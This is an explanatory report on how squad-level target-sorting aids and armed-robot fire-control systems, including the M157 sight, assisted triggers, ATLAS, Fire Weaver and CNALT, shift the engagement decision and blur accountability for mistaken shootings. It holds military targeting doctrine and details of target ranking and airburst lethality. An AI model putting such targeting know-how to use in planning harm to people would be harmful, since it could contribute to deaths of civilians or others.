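# Squad-level target-sorting systems and armed robots: who is accountable for the decision to fire

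## How a squad decides to fire, and what accountability means

Squad-level target-sorting systems are sensors and software that help a small group of infantry soldiers find targets, rank them and match them to weapons. Armed robots for these soldiers carry a gun, and the more capable ones search for a target, track it and wait for a person to approve the shot. Armies are now giving or offering their infantry weapon sights that share targets, programs that rank targets and pair them with shooters, and armed robots. Each takes over part of a judgement that one soldier, or a few soldiers within shouting distance, used to make.

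That judgement, the decision to use a weapon against a particular target, is called the engagement decision. A wrong decision may kill a civilian or a comrade, and somebody will want to know who is accountable for it. How a machine changes the answer depends on how a squad makes the decision without one.

### The squad

A US Army rifle squad has nine soldiers: a squad leader and two fire teams of four. Each fire team consists of a team leader, an automatic rifleman, a grenadier and a rifleman, according to a University of Akron text for officer cadets. The automatic rifleman carries a light machine gun and supplies most of the team's volume of fire. The grenadier uses a launcher to lob 40-millimetre grenades into places that flat-flying bullets cannot reach, and the rifleman fires well-aimed shots at single targets.

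In a fight, the squad leader's main job is to control everyone else's fire. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) makes the squad leader "responsible for everything the squad does or fails to do". Nearly the same words apply to the team leader below and the platoon leader above. On paper, then, when a rifleman fires a single bullet, three leaders each bear full responsibility for it rather than a share of it, in addition to any responsibility the rifleman bears.

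The platoon's heavier guns belong to a separate weapons squad, which can lend a two-soldier machine-gun team to a rifle squad. The gunner, normally the senior of the two, fires a weapon that can suppress an area out to 1,100 metres, and advises the rifle squad leader on how best to use it. The assistant gunner supplies ammunition, watches where the rounds land, calls corrections, and takes over if the gunner cannot continue. The assistant also watches for friendly soldiers beside the target or between it and the gun. Because optics narrow a soldier's field of view, as the U.S. Army warns in the same manual, the assistant is a safety check as well as a help with aiming.

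### Eight steps in one firefight

The Army already treats a squad's shooting as a chain of tasks. Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain*, a trade-site notice of an Army training circular, describes a standard series of linked actions that crews, teams and squads all use to bring fire onto a "confirmed threat". The infantry manual groups several of the early links as "target acquisition", which covers detecting, identifying and locating a target. Dividing the chain more finely, into eight steps, makes it easier to see which ones a machine has taken over. The first six (detect, identify, rank, assign, aim, authorise) make up the engagement decision. The seventh, firing, carries out that decision, and the eighth, assessing, checks the result.

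In an imaginary case, a squad with a machine-gun team holds a farm wall at the edge of a village, under orders to shoot only at people it has positively identified as enemy. A rifleman sees movement in a tree line 400 metres away and tells the team leader. The team leader looks through an optic and sees two men setting up a machine gun, four more with rifles, and a seventh figure to the left, beside a shed, holding something long. The first six are plainly enemy soldiers, but the team leader can't identify the seventh.

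The squad leader now has to rank the threats. The Army's principle is to destroy the greatest threat first, and vehicles and crew-served weapons are normally the most dangerous, so the enemy machine gun comes first. The order depends on the situation, and riflemen about to get around the squad's flank would outrank the gun. The U.S. Army's *Employing Fires*, a chapter of a 2007 field manual that the Army has since replaced, adds that the squad should shoot at the closer of two equal threats.

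The squad leader then assigns the enemy gun to the machine-gun team and the four riflemen to the right-hand fire team, and has the left-hand team keep watching the shed. Firing every weapon at the enemy gun, which the Army calls overkill, wastes ammunition and leaves the riflemen free to act, but if every weapon takes a different target, the gun may survive. The manual advises spreading fire, but never so much that the squad neglects the greatest threat.

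The gunner aims while the assistant checks that no friendly soldier is in the line of fire. The squad leader authorises the shot with a spoken command, and the gunner fires. The first burst falls short. The assistant calls a correction, the second burst hits, and the surviving riflemen run. The squad leader calls a cease-fire. The figure by the shed is alive and lying flat on the ground, still unidentified.

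| Step | What the step settles | Who does it in a squad without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something or someone is there | Any soldier, mostly within an assigned sector |
| Identify | What it is, and whether it is a lawful target | The soldier who sees it, with the team or squad leader where time allows |
| Rank | Which target matters most | The squad leader, within priorities from the platoon leader; each soldier for targets in the same sector |
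| Assign | Which weapon takes which target | The squad leader between teams, the team leader within a team |
| Aim | Where the weapon points | The rifleman, grenadier or gunner, with corrections from the assistant gunner |
| Authorise | Whether anyone may shoot | The squad leader or a higher leader by command, or the individual soldier under rules given beforehand |
| Fire | The moment of the shot | The soldier with a finger on the trigger |
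| Assess | Whether to correct, shift or stop | The assistant gunner and squad leader; any soldier may call a cease-fire |

Real fights are seldom so orderly. The University of Akron text describes a soldier named Rieman, whose squad came under fire from a palm grove. Shot in the arm and chest, with wounded men around him and almost no ammunition left, he fired 15 grenades at the attackers until they stopped shooting. In a moment like that, one person may do nearly all eight steps within seconds without having to pass anything to anyone else, though the steps remain distinct.

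A squad does not need clearance from a higher headquarters to fire its rifles and machine guns, according to the U.S. Army chapter of 2007. These are direct-fire weapons, which soldiers aim through the weapon's own sight. Artillery, by contrast, needs a separate observer and a request to another unit. Any care taken in deciding to fire a direct-fire weapon therefore has to come from the squad itself or from rules it already has.

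### Commands, sectors and rules

A fire command is the leader's order in a fixed format. The U.S. Army's 2024 manual lists nine elements: an alert that names who is to shoot, the weapon or ammunition, a description of the target, its direction, its range, the method, any control such as a fire pattern, the execution, and the termination. The weapon, range and control are optional. The squad leader at the farm wall might call the gun team, describe the target as a machine gun, give "tree line, four hundred", and hold everyone's fire with "at my command" until the gunner is ready. The format puts identification, ranking and assignment into a few words that the whole squad can hear, so a soldier who knows the description is wrong has a chance to object.

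Soldiers have much broader authority to stop fire than to start it. Any soldier may call "cease fire" for any reason, and the call ends the fire command no matter who gave it.

Squads assign some targets in advance through sectors of fire, each a defined area that a soldier, weapon or team must cover. Soldiers deal with targets in their primary sector first, look to a secondary sector if the first is empty, and do not shoot outside those sectors unless a leader directs them to. Fire patterns are more specific. Under "frontal" fire, for instance, the left-most weapon takes the left-most target and everyone works inwards. Sectors and fire patterns both help with de-confliction, which means preventing two shooters from taking the same target by mistake, or from firing into each other or into protected people. For the same purpose, a leader may draw a restrictive fire line, beyond which nobody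 shoots without coordinating first.

Higher authorities issue rules of engagement, which state when soldiers may use force and within what limits, define who counts as a combatant, and always preserve the right of self-defence. National policy, the mission and the law of war shape these rules. Within them, a platoon leader sets a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", soldiers fire only if fired on or ordered to fire. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets "positively identified as enemy". Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

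Positive identification is how certain a soldier must be that a target is lawful before firing. The definition of "weapons tight" gives no percentage or checklist for this, so the soldier has to judge when the evidence is good enough. The status protects the figure by the shed for as long as nobody can tell what he is. "Weapons free" alone would not protect him, and his life would depend on the rules of engagement and the soldier who applied them. The Army's case for the looser status is that soldiers cannot accurately tell targets apart in battle beyond 2,000 metres, and a leader who knows that no friendly troops are near may let them fire anyway. "Weapons free" also permits a unit with electronic identification equipment to fire on an unknown target that gives no friendly reply, in which case a device has already done part of the identifying.

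Leaders choose how much authority to fire they keep for themselves. According to the U.S. Army's 2007 account, the surest way to control subordinates' fire is to withhold the authority to shoot, and the surest way to give them freedom is to issue rules and conditions in advance. A condition can be quite mechanical. One example of a trigger in the newer manual is three or more enemy combat vehicles crossing a given line. So human squads also sometimes open fire without a new order, on a condition that somebody set hours before. The difference from a machine is that a person applies the condition and may notice that the three vehicles are ambulances.

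### Where machines come in

The case for automating parts of this is largely about range and time. The National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013) called for a small-unit leader to be able to see movement out to 1,800 metres and to tell armed men from civilians out to 900. Intelligence analysts may spend minutes or hours on such data, but a squad needs it within a few seconds. The council concluded that only automation could provide it that quickly without distracting the soldiers from the fight. For sensors that feed targeting data to weapons, it expected the operator to spend the time "prioritizing and confirming targets". Developers have since written software that prioritises targets too.

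In the infantry manual, fire control is what a leader does to direct the unit's shooting. Engineers use the term for the sensors and computing that help a weapon hit its target and, increasingly, help choose the target, which is the sense used below. Aided target recognition is software that marks possible targets in a sensor image for a person to judge. A robotic assistant gunner is a machine that spots or tracks targets, or aims or carries a gun, for a human who keeps the decision to fire. The name can mislead, because a human assistant gunner also looks out for friendly soldiers near the line of fire and can call a halt, while a machine that tracks targets very well may do neither.

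The usual way to describe human control over such a weapon is by the person's place in a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. A weapon with the human out of the loop, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement. (United States policy has definitions of its own.)

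The boundaries between in, on and out of the loop are not firm. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between on and out of the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a set area. The entry places the gun out of the loop, even though a commander can turn it off, because once switched on it selects and engages targets on its own. The entry adds that a person's ability to monitor such a weapon and react falls far short of the machine's. An off switch gives little control if nobody can reach it in time. The entry also classes as "on the loop" a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has chosen. By the definitions above, that rifle has a human in the loop, because it cannot fire until a person chooses the target.

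All three loop terms describe authorising, the sixth row of the table, and barely cover the other seven rows. A person can have final approval over a target that software has found, labelled, ranked and assigned.

### Four meanings of accountability

Accountability for a shooting can mean four different things. Criminal liability is a person's own guilt under criminal law, which for serious crimes normally requires a guilty mind as well as an act. Command responsibility is a commander's legal liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. State responsibility requires a country whose forces broke international law to stop the violation and make reparation, even if no soldier stands trial. Moral answerability means that others can fairly ask a person to explain the act, and can fairly blame that person if the explanation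 is bad.

The U.S. Army chapter makes platoon and squad leaders the first in the chain of command who are "legally and morally responsible" for their subordinates' fire. The phrase joins legal and moral responsibility, but even in ordinary cases a leader can have one without the other. A squad leader who orders fire on a farmer after an honest and careful mistake may have committed no crime and still owe the family an explanation.

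Suppose the figure by the shed was a farmer with a hoe, and the squad shot him. If no machines were involved, an investigator knows whom to question: the team leader about what was visible, the squad leader about the order, and the gunner and assistant about why neither called a halt. Now suppose recognition software drew a box around the farmer, and a second program ranked him first because he was closest and assigned him to a robotic gun. The gun aimed itself, and the squad leader, with perhaps three seconds to look, pressed the button to approve. Five of the eight steps are no longer done by the soldiers who did them before, but the squad leader is still responsible for everything the squad does.

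When several people and machines share the steps in a decision to fire, responsibility might fall on whoever pressed the button, or on the commander who sent the system out and the engineers who built it. It might be divided among them all. Or each of them might have done a reasonable job, so that it would be unfair to blame any of them. *Warfare* leans towards seeing the person who chose to use the weapon as a better candidate for guilt than the weapon itself, but concedes that blaming that person may be unfair when a machine behaves unpredictably.

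## Rifle sights that share targets and time the shot

An electronic sight can take over a small part of the engagement decision. Some sights share a target's location with other soldiers, and others calculate where to aim. The US Army has also studied triggers that delay the shot until the aim is right. In every case, a soldier still decides to fire, but may be relying on information from another person or a machine.

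Target hand-off means sending a target's location from one soldier's or machine's sight to another's. In a squad without linked sights, a soldier calls out the location ("tree line, four hundred") or points, and the others then have to find the same target.

### The Canadian-Dutch experiment

Defence researchers from Canada and the Netherlands tested target hand-off in a simulator (Levesque, Banko and Binsch, 2015, *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System*). They recruited 13 Canadian infantrymen. Eight formed a section, roughly the Canadian equivalent of a squad, with a commander, a second in command and six riflemen. Four others played the enemy or civilians, directed by a lieutenant who also acted as platoon leader. The players sat at desktop computers running Virtual Battlespace 2, a military training game, and the section talked over an open intercom.

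A soldier could mark any point in view, such as a person or a building, and the mark appeared in every teammate's sight. A red arrow showed teammates facing away from the marked point which way to turn, and a flashing red diamond showed the point once it came into view. The researchers set sensor error and network delay to zero, so the diamond always appeared exactly where the first soldier had put it.

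The section played 64 missions, half of them with hand-off. Of the 64, half were patrols among about 300 simulated civilians, and half were attacks with 15 to 25 civilians nearby. Some patrols had no enemy at all. Members of the section could die only in the attacks with an accurate enemy, so the comparison of casualties rests on eight missions with hand-off and eight without.

The section took 17 casualties in the eight missions with hand-off and 15 in the eight without. If hand-off made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71 per cent of the time (p = 0.71). The section lost two men in 12 of the 16 missions and either one or three in the other four, so casualty counts could hardly have shown a modest benefit.

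The other measure was the time from each enemy shooter's first shot until the section put him out of action. The researchers had about 80 of these times for each condition and again found no significant difference (p = 0.68 with all missions pooled).

A result like this could mean that the system is useless or that its benefit is too small for the experiment to detect. Levesque and colleagues therefore also used Bayesian analysis to estimate how large the effect could plausibly be. They described the survival times with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve whose average is a shape number, k, multiplied by a scale number, θ. The shape was almost the same with and without hand-off, so they fixed k at 0.66, which makes the ratio of average survival times equal to the ratio of the two θ values. The best-fitting θ was 1.7 without hand-off and 1.3 with it.

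They assumed beforehand that all values of θ were equally likely. Their most probable estimate was that hand-off shortened enemy survival by about 20 per cent, and they put the chance that it shortened survival at all at 87 per cent. The 95 per cent interval ran from 53 per cent shorter to 15 per cent longer, though the paper's discussion gives the upper limit as 12 per cent.

That 87 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds. It depends on the assumption that hand-off had some effect, and all the data came from one group of eight men playing the same few kinds of mission. Levesque and colleagues expect any benefit in the field to be smaller, because real sensors make errors and real networks lag. Players also see and hear less in a game than they would outdoors, which makes any aid to awareness look more useful. Hand-off also doesn't help against a gunman nobody has spotted.

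The soldiers' opinions of the system were more favorable than the measured results. They rated it useful for finding targets and said it made them more effective. They also reported slightly more mental demand when using it under high threat, although their overall workload scores did not change.

How they used it matters more for accountability. The second in command broadcast marks for an average of 23.7 seconds per mission, compared with 0.3 seconds for the commander and 3.5 to 4.9 seconds for a typical rifleman. The paper attributes over 70 per cent of all use to the second in command, but it seems to have treated the averages per rifleman as totals. Counting all six riflemen, his share is about half. The pattern fits the section's tactics, in which he led the four soldiers who gave supporting fire, and he pointed out targets to the four who assaulted. The commander thought he was using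 the system a great deal, perhaps because he was following everyone else's marks.

The soldiers marked targets and landmarks but hardly ever civilians. According to the paper's results, they did not mark civilians at all; according to its discussion, they did so infrequently, with the commander as an exception. Either way, the shared picture contained very little information about whom to spare. Neither measure of effectiveness counted civilians shot, so the experiment does not show whether hand-off makes mistaken shootings more or less common.

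The soldiers also objected on practical grounds to putting the system on a rifle. Marking a person meant pointing a weapon at him, which is a bad idea in a crowded street and may reveal the section's intentions. They suggested a separate device worn on the head.

### What a mark leaves out

Suppose the squad at the farm wall had linked sights, and the team leader marked the unidentified figure by the shed so that the others would watch him. A rifleman at the far end of the wall would see a red diamond on a man holding something long. The diamond would show where the man was, but not that the team leader was unsure about him. In the simulation, soldiers used marks to share a target, assign one to somebody or point out a landmark. Levesque and colleagues describe only two symbols, the arrow and the diamond, and soldiers had to learn from the intercom what a mark meant.

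Soldiers routinely fired on each other's word long before sights had electronics, and they still do. A machine gunner ordered to fire at a tree line may never see the enemy there. A target mark shared between sights reaches everyone faster and more precisely than a spoken fire command, but it lacks the description that lets others challenge the command. A second soldier may fire on the first soldier's judgement without having seen the grounds for it, or even knowing whether the first had judged the man to be an enemy.

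If the figure turns out to be a farmer, the team leader can truthfully tell an investigator that he marked a man to be watched, and the rifleman can truthfully say that he fired at a marked target. The investigator can question both, and might blame the team leader for not explaining the mark and the rifleman for shooting without checking. But each may have thought the other was identifying the target. "Weapons tight" requires positive identification, so a squad with linked sights needs to settle beforehand whether a mark meets that requirement.

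Electronic records would only partly help. The simulator logged who made each mark, when and for how long, and who fired and where the round landed. But every mark appeared in every sight automatically, so Levesque and colleagues could not measure how much anyone used the marks they received. An investigator with similar logs could show that a mark came before a shot, but not that the shooter relied on it.

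Real marks would also sometimes be in the wrong place. At 400 metres, a compass error of one degree moves a mark by about seven metres, which might be enough to shift it from the enemy machine gun to the man by the shed. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it ruled out that kind of mistake.

### The M157

The US Army's M157, called the XM157 before it was fielded, is the most ambitious sight now reaching ordinary infantry. It fits the Army's new 6.8-millimetre rifles and automatic rifles. *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a magnifying optic with a laser rangefinder, aiming lasers, environmental sensors, a compass, a ballistic calculator, a wireless link and a display laid over the view. According to Military Times' *Army to field new rifle, machine gun and optic in 2024* (2023),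 the soldier aims and presses a button, and the sight adjusts for distance and bullet drop.

The M157 mainly takes over part of the aiming. Its magnification also helps a soldier identify a target, but the soldier still does the identifying. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, describes the wireless link as a connection to "Soldier mounted subsystems", meaning equipment on the soldier's own body, whereas the link in the Canadian-Dutch simulation was between different soldiers' sights.

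An older Army system shows how aiming can improve faster than identification. It sends the picture from a thermal rifle sight wirelessly to the soldier's night-vision goggles, so the soldier can shoot around a corner or over a wall. *Army's New Sighting System Could Lead to Reckless Shooting and Fratricide* (Cox, 2020) describes a test in which National Guard soldiers hit an average of 17 of 40 targets with their existing optics and 34 of 40 with the new equipment. The figures came from the general in charge of the programme, and the soldiers had a couple of hours' training before the second shoot, which may explain part of the improvement.

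A former special operations soldier told Cox that beyond 100 yards a person can look like a heated blob in a thermal sight, with nothing to distinguish friend from enemy. Newer goggles help by blending thermal and ordinary night vision, but turning up the thermal image hides details such as uniforms and the curve of a rifle's magazine. A soldier who hits his targets twice as often will also hit more of the people he has misidentified.

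The Army began fielding the M157 in March 2024 and is still doing so. Its contract allows for up to 250,000 of the sights, according to Military Times' *Sensor upgrades next up for the Army's new rifle and machine gun* (2024). The Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* includes a request for money to buy 20,402 more. The Army had received about 50,000 M7 rifles, which use the sight, when it switched to the M8, a shorter, lighter carbine that will go to its first units in December 2026, according to Military Times' *It's official* (2026). The M8 works with the same sight, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army accepts first delivery of XM8 Carbine* (2026).

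*Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025) reported that users assessed the sight negatively in the 2024 tests, and complaints about its ergonomics persisted in DOT&E's following report. DOT&E also found that most of the automatic rifles fitted with the M157 did not "retain zero" in an operational assessment or an airborne test, meaning that their bullets no longer landed where the sight indicated. This matters for blame as well as accuracy, since a soldier can identify the right target, aim carefully and still hit someone else because of a fault that was invisible through the sight.

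### What the Army planned to add

The Army intended to add capabilities to the sight. Cohen and Koerner (2019), in *Target Acquisition Fire Control Technologies for Next Generation Systems*, listed "growth technologies" that included automatic target recognition, target tracking, facial recognition, wind sensing and "Advanced Network Lethality".

An Army engineer's slides from the same month, *Evolution in Small Arms Fire Control Technologies* (Towers, 2019), go into more detail. They describe a project called Shooter AID, software embedded in the weapon that would prioritise targets and allocate them between the battlefield network, the helmet display and the weapon. Another project would infer a person's intent from movement and posture and use the result in setting priorities. With both in place, a soldier's sight would hold a program's judgements about who is dangerous and who should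 shoot whom. Towers also warned that a sight's weight and power supply must be traded off against the speed and reliability of its recognition.

The M157 does not yet fulfill these plans. Neither DOT&E's description of the sight nor the one in the 2027 budget request includes target recognition or tracking. In 2024 the Army was still asking industry for sensors that could "plug and play" on top of the M157.

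### Triggers that choose the instant

On an ordinary rifle, the soldier decides both whether to shoot and exactly when, and a slight tremor at that moment can cause a miss. With an assisted trigger, the soldier still chooses the target and pulls the trigger, but the weapon controls the timing of the shot. Software tracks the target through a camera on the weapon and compares its position with the point of aim. The electronics fire the round only when the aim falls within a set area on the target. Towers's plans paired the Army's digital sight with either an electro-mechanical trigger of this general kind or a steerable weapon that corrects its own aim.

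A larger aiming area lets the rifle fire sooner but allows hits near the edge, while a smaller one makes the soldier wait for a better shot. *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a set of Army Research Laboratory slides by Tweedell from about 2022, proposed experiments to measure this trade-off. Whoever sets the area decides in advance how accurate the aim must be, which a rifleman otherwise judges shot by shot.

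The soldier remains in the loop because the rifle cannot fire without a trigger pull. But the shot comes after the soldier has consented to it, and in between a child may run into the line of fire or the target may raise his hands. Even if releasing the trigger cancels the shot, the soldier has to notice and react in time. Accountability would be harder to assign after a tracking error. If two people cross paths and the software transfers its lock from one to the other, the rifle may fire at somebody the soldier never chose, even though the soldier pulled the trigger.

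The devices divide the work as follows. The last column combines the assisted trigger with recognition software, as in Tweedell's proposed experiments.

| Step | Linked sights in the 2015 simulation | M157 as issued | Assisted trigger with target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Any soldier, who can then alert the rest with a mark | The soldier | The soldier or the software |
| Identify | The soldier who marks, the soldier who fires, or both | The soldier, with magnification | The software suggests a label and the soldier judges it |
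| Rank | Soldiers and their leaders | Soldiers and their leaders | Soldiers and their leaders |
| Assign | Leaders, by voice or by mark | Leaders, by voice | Leaders, by voice |
| Aim | The soldier, guided to the mark | The soldier, with a calculated correction | The soldier, while software checks the aim |
| Authorise | A leader or the soldier | A leader or the soldier | A leader or the soldier |
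| Fire | The soldier | The soldier | The electronics, after the soldier pulls the trigger |

### Why recognition on a rifle is brittle

Most of the planned additions depend on software that can tell a target from everything else in view. Tweedell's slides describe current artificial intelligence for small arms as "brittle and narrowly-defined". Aided target recognition can fail in situations missing from its training data, or when enemies change their appearance or tactics. Training it requires many relevant, accurately labelled images, and military images of that kind are extremely hard to get. Developing and deploying a new model is also slow, which gives enemies time to change again.

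Image recognition has improved since those slides, so "brittle" may be too harsh for the best software today. But an army still cannot photograph an enemy's next disguise in advance, and the processor still has to run on a battery that a soldier can carry.

The laboratory's proposed remedy was to learn from the soldiers. *Intelligent squad weapon* (2019), a paper on how to present machine information to a shooter, argued that dismounted soldiers need to be able to correct the software. Their feedback would reduce the amount of training data it needs and help it adapt as the battlefield changes. Tweedell's version avoids giving the soldier extra work. Motion sensors on the weapon record how the soldier handles it, and a program sorts the movements into categories such as raising the weapon, holding a steady aim, following a moving target and firing. The program recognised these actions with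 95 per cent accuracy, but recognising an enemy is a much harder problem.

Tweedell proposed using these movements to label new images in the field and to steady the tracking software. When the software loses a target, for example, it can use the motion data to keep its box at the target's last known position in the landscape. A soldier who mistakes the box for a current sighting may fire at an empty bush or at whoever has since walked behind it.

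Another weakness of labelling images from the way soldiers aim is that soldiers also point rifles at people they only want to see better. In the Canadian-Dutch simulation, they had to aim at people to mark them at all. Aiming shows that a person interested the soldier, so software that treats it as a sign of a threat could learn to mark farmers. A soldier who later trusted that mark would be relying on the passing suspicions of people he had never met.

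## Software that ranks targets and assigns shooters

A rifle sight helps one soldier at a time. Armies are now also writing software for a leader's job of deciding which target matters most and who should shoot at it.

Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisition chief, argued for this kind of software to the defence journalist Osborn. He imagined a unit facing eight vehicles and asked, "does everyone have to decide on their own?" He proposed a program that would look at all eight and distribute the unit's fire among them. He called this "an AI program on top of an AI program" because other programs would already have found and labelled the vehicles. The upper program works only from the labels it receives, so if a lower program labels a tractor as a tank, the upper one will rank it as a tank.

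### ATLAS

The US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS) is for armoured vehicles rather than soldiers on foot, but journalists have described its operation in enough detail to follow step by step. The Army showed it to reporters in October 2020 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, on a test vehicle with a 50-millimetre cannon in an unmanned turret.

C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a turret topped by an infrared sensor, which rotates constantly and feeds images to software that detects possible threats. Pictures of these threats line up on the left of a touchscreen. When the operator touches one, the turret turns to point the gun at the centre of the target, and the software recommends ammunition and either a single shot or a burst. The operator can accept the recommendation and fire, change the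 settings first, or break off the engagement, and the whole sequence can take seconds.

A reporter for Breaking Defense, a military news site, tried the screen with the firing button disabled. The target list contained dummy soldiers, dummy vehicles and a real pick-up truck. Both armed groups and farmers drive pick-ups, and the operator had a black-and-white infrared close-up to tell them apart.

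The label also affects how much harm a mistake does. When the reporter touched a vehicle, the system recommended one armour-piercing round, but when he touched the infantry, it selected a burst of shells set to explode among them and adjusted the bursts to the shape of the group. Army scientists had calculated that two well-placed airbursts could kill as many infantry as 96 non-explosive rounds. They would be just as deadly to villagers mislabelled as infantry.

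In 2020, ATLAS did not yet rank targets. The developers planned to add an algorithm that would show the operator which targets were the biggest threats, but the operator still chose the order by touch.

The trials that autumn tested the interface more than the rest of the system. According to Breaking Defense, 44 soldiers had used ATLAS since August, none of them with live ammunition. C4ISRNET puts the number at 40 and reports that most of the testing was in virtual reality. According to a demonstration video, an operator could engage three targets in the time it now takes to engage one, but officials declined to tell reporters how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew. Neither article reports how often the software listed non-targets or missed real targets.

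ATLAS might also reduce the number of people who look at a target before anyone fires. In an Abrams tank, the commander scans for threats and picks one, and the gunner then finds it in a separate sight, so two people have a chance to notice a mistake. The Army wanted artificial intelligence to let one person do both jobs. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted this was wise, because a modern network brings in so much information that interpreting it may require a dedicated crew member. The Army is still pursuing smaller crews. Popular Science's *The Army's next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition* reports that the planned XM30 infantry carrier will have a crew of two, one fewer than the vehicle it replaces, and will have target recognition from the start.

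### Deciding by omission

When soldiers used the list, touching a picture moved their view to the possible target, and they easily lost track of where they had been scanning. Snyder (2021), in *Army researchers, Soldiers test new sensor capabilities*, reports that the engineers added a function to return the view to its earlier position, which soldiers then tested. Soldiers still lose scanning time while they look at the possible target.

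The list influences a soldier's decision even when the soldier is free to reject every item on it. If the software fails to detect a man in a hedge, no picture of him appears, and a busy soldier may assume the hedge is empty. The ranking also affects whom the crew examines. If seven possible targets appear and the crew has time for three, the ranking determines which four go unexamined. The crew may miss a rocket gunner ranked fifth, leaving him time to fire, while they point a gun at a farmer ranked second and spend perhaps a few seconds examining him.

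A list of targets also leaves out people who are not targets, such as a child sitting near the enemy machine gun, and alternatives to firing, such as waiting, shouting a warning or letting a man surrender. A squad leader looking at the list has to remember all of these, which he can consider without prompting when he looks at the scene.

An investigator would find it hard to hold anyone responsible for such omissions. The soldier can explain why he fired at the second picture on the screen, but he may be unable to explain why he didn't look behind the shed, because he never decided not to look there.

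### What became of ATLAS

Soldiers tried ATLAS on an Abrams tank in November 2022, during five weeks of mock combat in California. The caption to DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023), a set of official photographs, credits ATLAS with a "wide range" of target-finding, tracking and reporting abilities but gives no test results. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* identified the sensor in the photographs when the military published them three months later. The Army does not seem to have announced since then that it has fielded or cancelled ATLAS.

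The Army is still developing similar recognition software under other names. The Army centre that co-developed ATLAS is working on software that would help a squad find targets with small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025). A new long-range sensor for scouts, FALCONS, will also have aided recognition, and 13 soldiers commented on its early designs in February 2026, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*. It is unclear whether either project reuses ATLAS's software.

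Software must tell targets apart before it can rank them, and recent trials suggest that recognition remains the weak point. In November 2025 the 4th Infantry Division used aided recognition in a live exercise after training the software for a week on the wrecked vehicles that the division used for target practice, according to Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025). The software identified one target, and the division hoped it would learn to tell several apart, Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reported. The manufacturer BAE Systems planned to test its own recognition software on Army vehicles early in 2026, and claimed that soldiers with such help always beat soldiers without it.

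### Fire Weaver

ATLAS serves one gun, while Fire Weaver, from the Israeli company Rafael, connects the sensors and weapons of a whole battalion (several hundred soldiers) and chooses among the shooters. Its designers built it into binoculars, target-spotting devices and weapon sights.

Defense Update, a trade publication, compares the software to an exchange. A unit that has found an enemy publishes a "tender", a request for fire that gives the target's exact location. Each weapon in the network then has a "bid" based on whether it is in range, ready and able to fire safely, and on how quickly and cheaply it can do the job. The software checks the options against safety limits, keep-out zones (areas where nobody may fire) and rules of engagement, then picks a shooter. DN Defence's *Fire Weaver*, a supplier's description, lists assigning the best shooters to "many targets in parallel" among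 the system's main functions.

The chosen shooter sees the target marked in the sight, from the shooter's own angle. The display shows much more than the plain red diamond that Canadian soldiers shared in their simulator. It includes friendly troops and uninvolved people nearby, but only if somebody has noticed them and entered them into the system.

A battalion command post must approve engagements, and the operators of the sensor and the weapon must both agree before the weapon fires, as Cranny-Evans (2020) reported for the defence publisher Janes. An attack officer at the command post can approve, decline or change the software's choice, according to Defense Update. The officer also sets the safety zones, time limits and "level of autonomous activity" in advance.

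On paper, this arrangement is stricter than in a rifle squad, where one soldier can do everything alone. But a Rafael representative told a conference that the sequence takes five seconds because nobody needs to talk on the radio. Without that conversation, nobody has the chance to challenge a spoken description. When three people see the same mark and press a button in turn, the other two may only be confirming the sensor operator's judgement, unless they have some view of their own.

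Israel's defence ministry bought the system in early 2020. Rafael expected it to enter service that year, while Defense Update gave 2022 as the date for the first brigade. According to iHLS's *Sensor-to-Shooter System Demonstrated for US Army*, a US Army platoon has also tried the system, and the software proposed which weapon to pair with which target. These accounts all rely heavily on the manufacturer and describe how the system should work, so they are poor evidence of how it performs in combat.

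### FIRESTORM and CNALT

The US Army has tested programs with the same purpose. In the Arizona desert in 2020, one called FIRESTORM ranked targets, calculated which units were best placed to attack them and sent the data directly to their weapons. It could also turn a vehicle's roof-mounted gun towards the target. In Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*, the general in charge of the vehicles said that a human had to confirm that a target was an enemy or a threat before any engagement, and that a human pulled the trigger. The first check does more to protect a farmer with a hoe, because it makes identification a separate task.

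A newer program, Collaborative Networked Armaments Lethality Technology (CNALT), operates at the platoon level and plugs into the Tactical Assault Kit, the Army's battlefield software for soldiers. *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* (Kowal and Rider, 2025), an article on the Army's own website, describes a demonstration at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 21 April to 1 May 2025. A platoon leader used CNALT to match targets to armed drones, and the software helped send the resulting fire missions to the ground stations where soldiers controlled the aircraft. The Army says this cut the time for a drone mission from minutes to seconds, compared with voice radio. The article gives no error rate.

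| Step | ATLAS prototype, 2020 | Fire Weaver as its makers describe it | CNALT demonstration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software | Soldiers and sensors, with recognition software | Kowal and Rider do not say |
| Identify | Software suggests, the operator judges | The unit that requests fire, with recognition software | Kowal and Rider do not say |
| Rank | The operator, with an algorithm to follow | Software, within the attack officer's settings | Software, from guidance that the platoon leader enters |
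| Assign | Only one gun; software recommends ammunition | Software | Software and the soldiers who operate it |
| Aim | The turret, after the operator touches a picture | The weapon's operator, guided by a mark in the sight | Drone operators |
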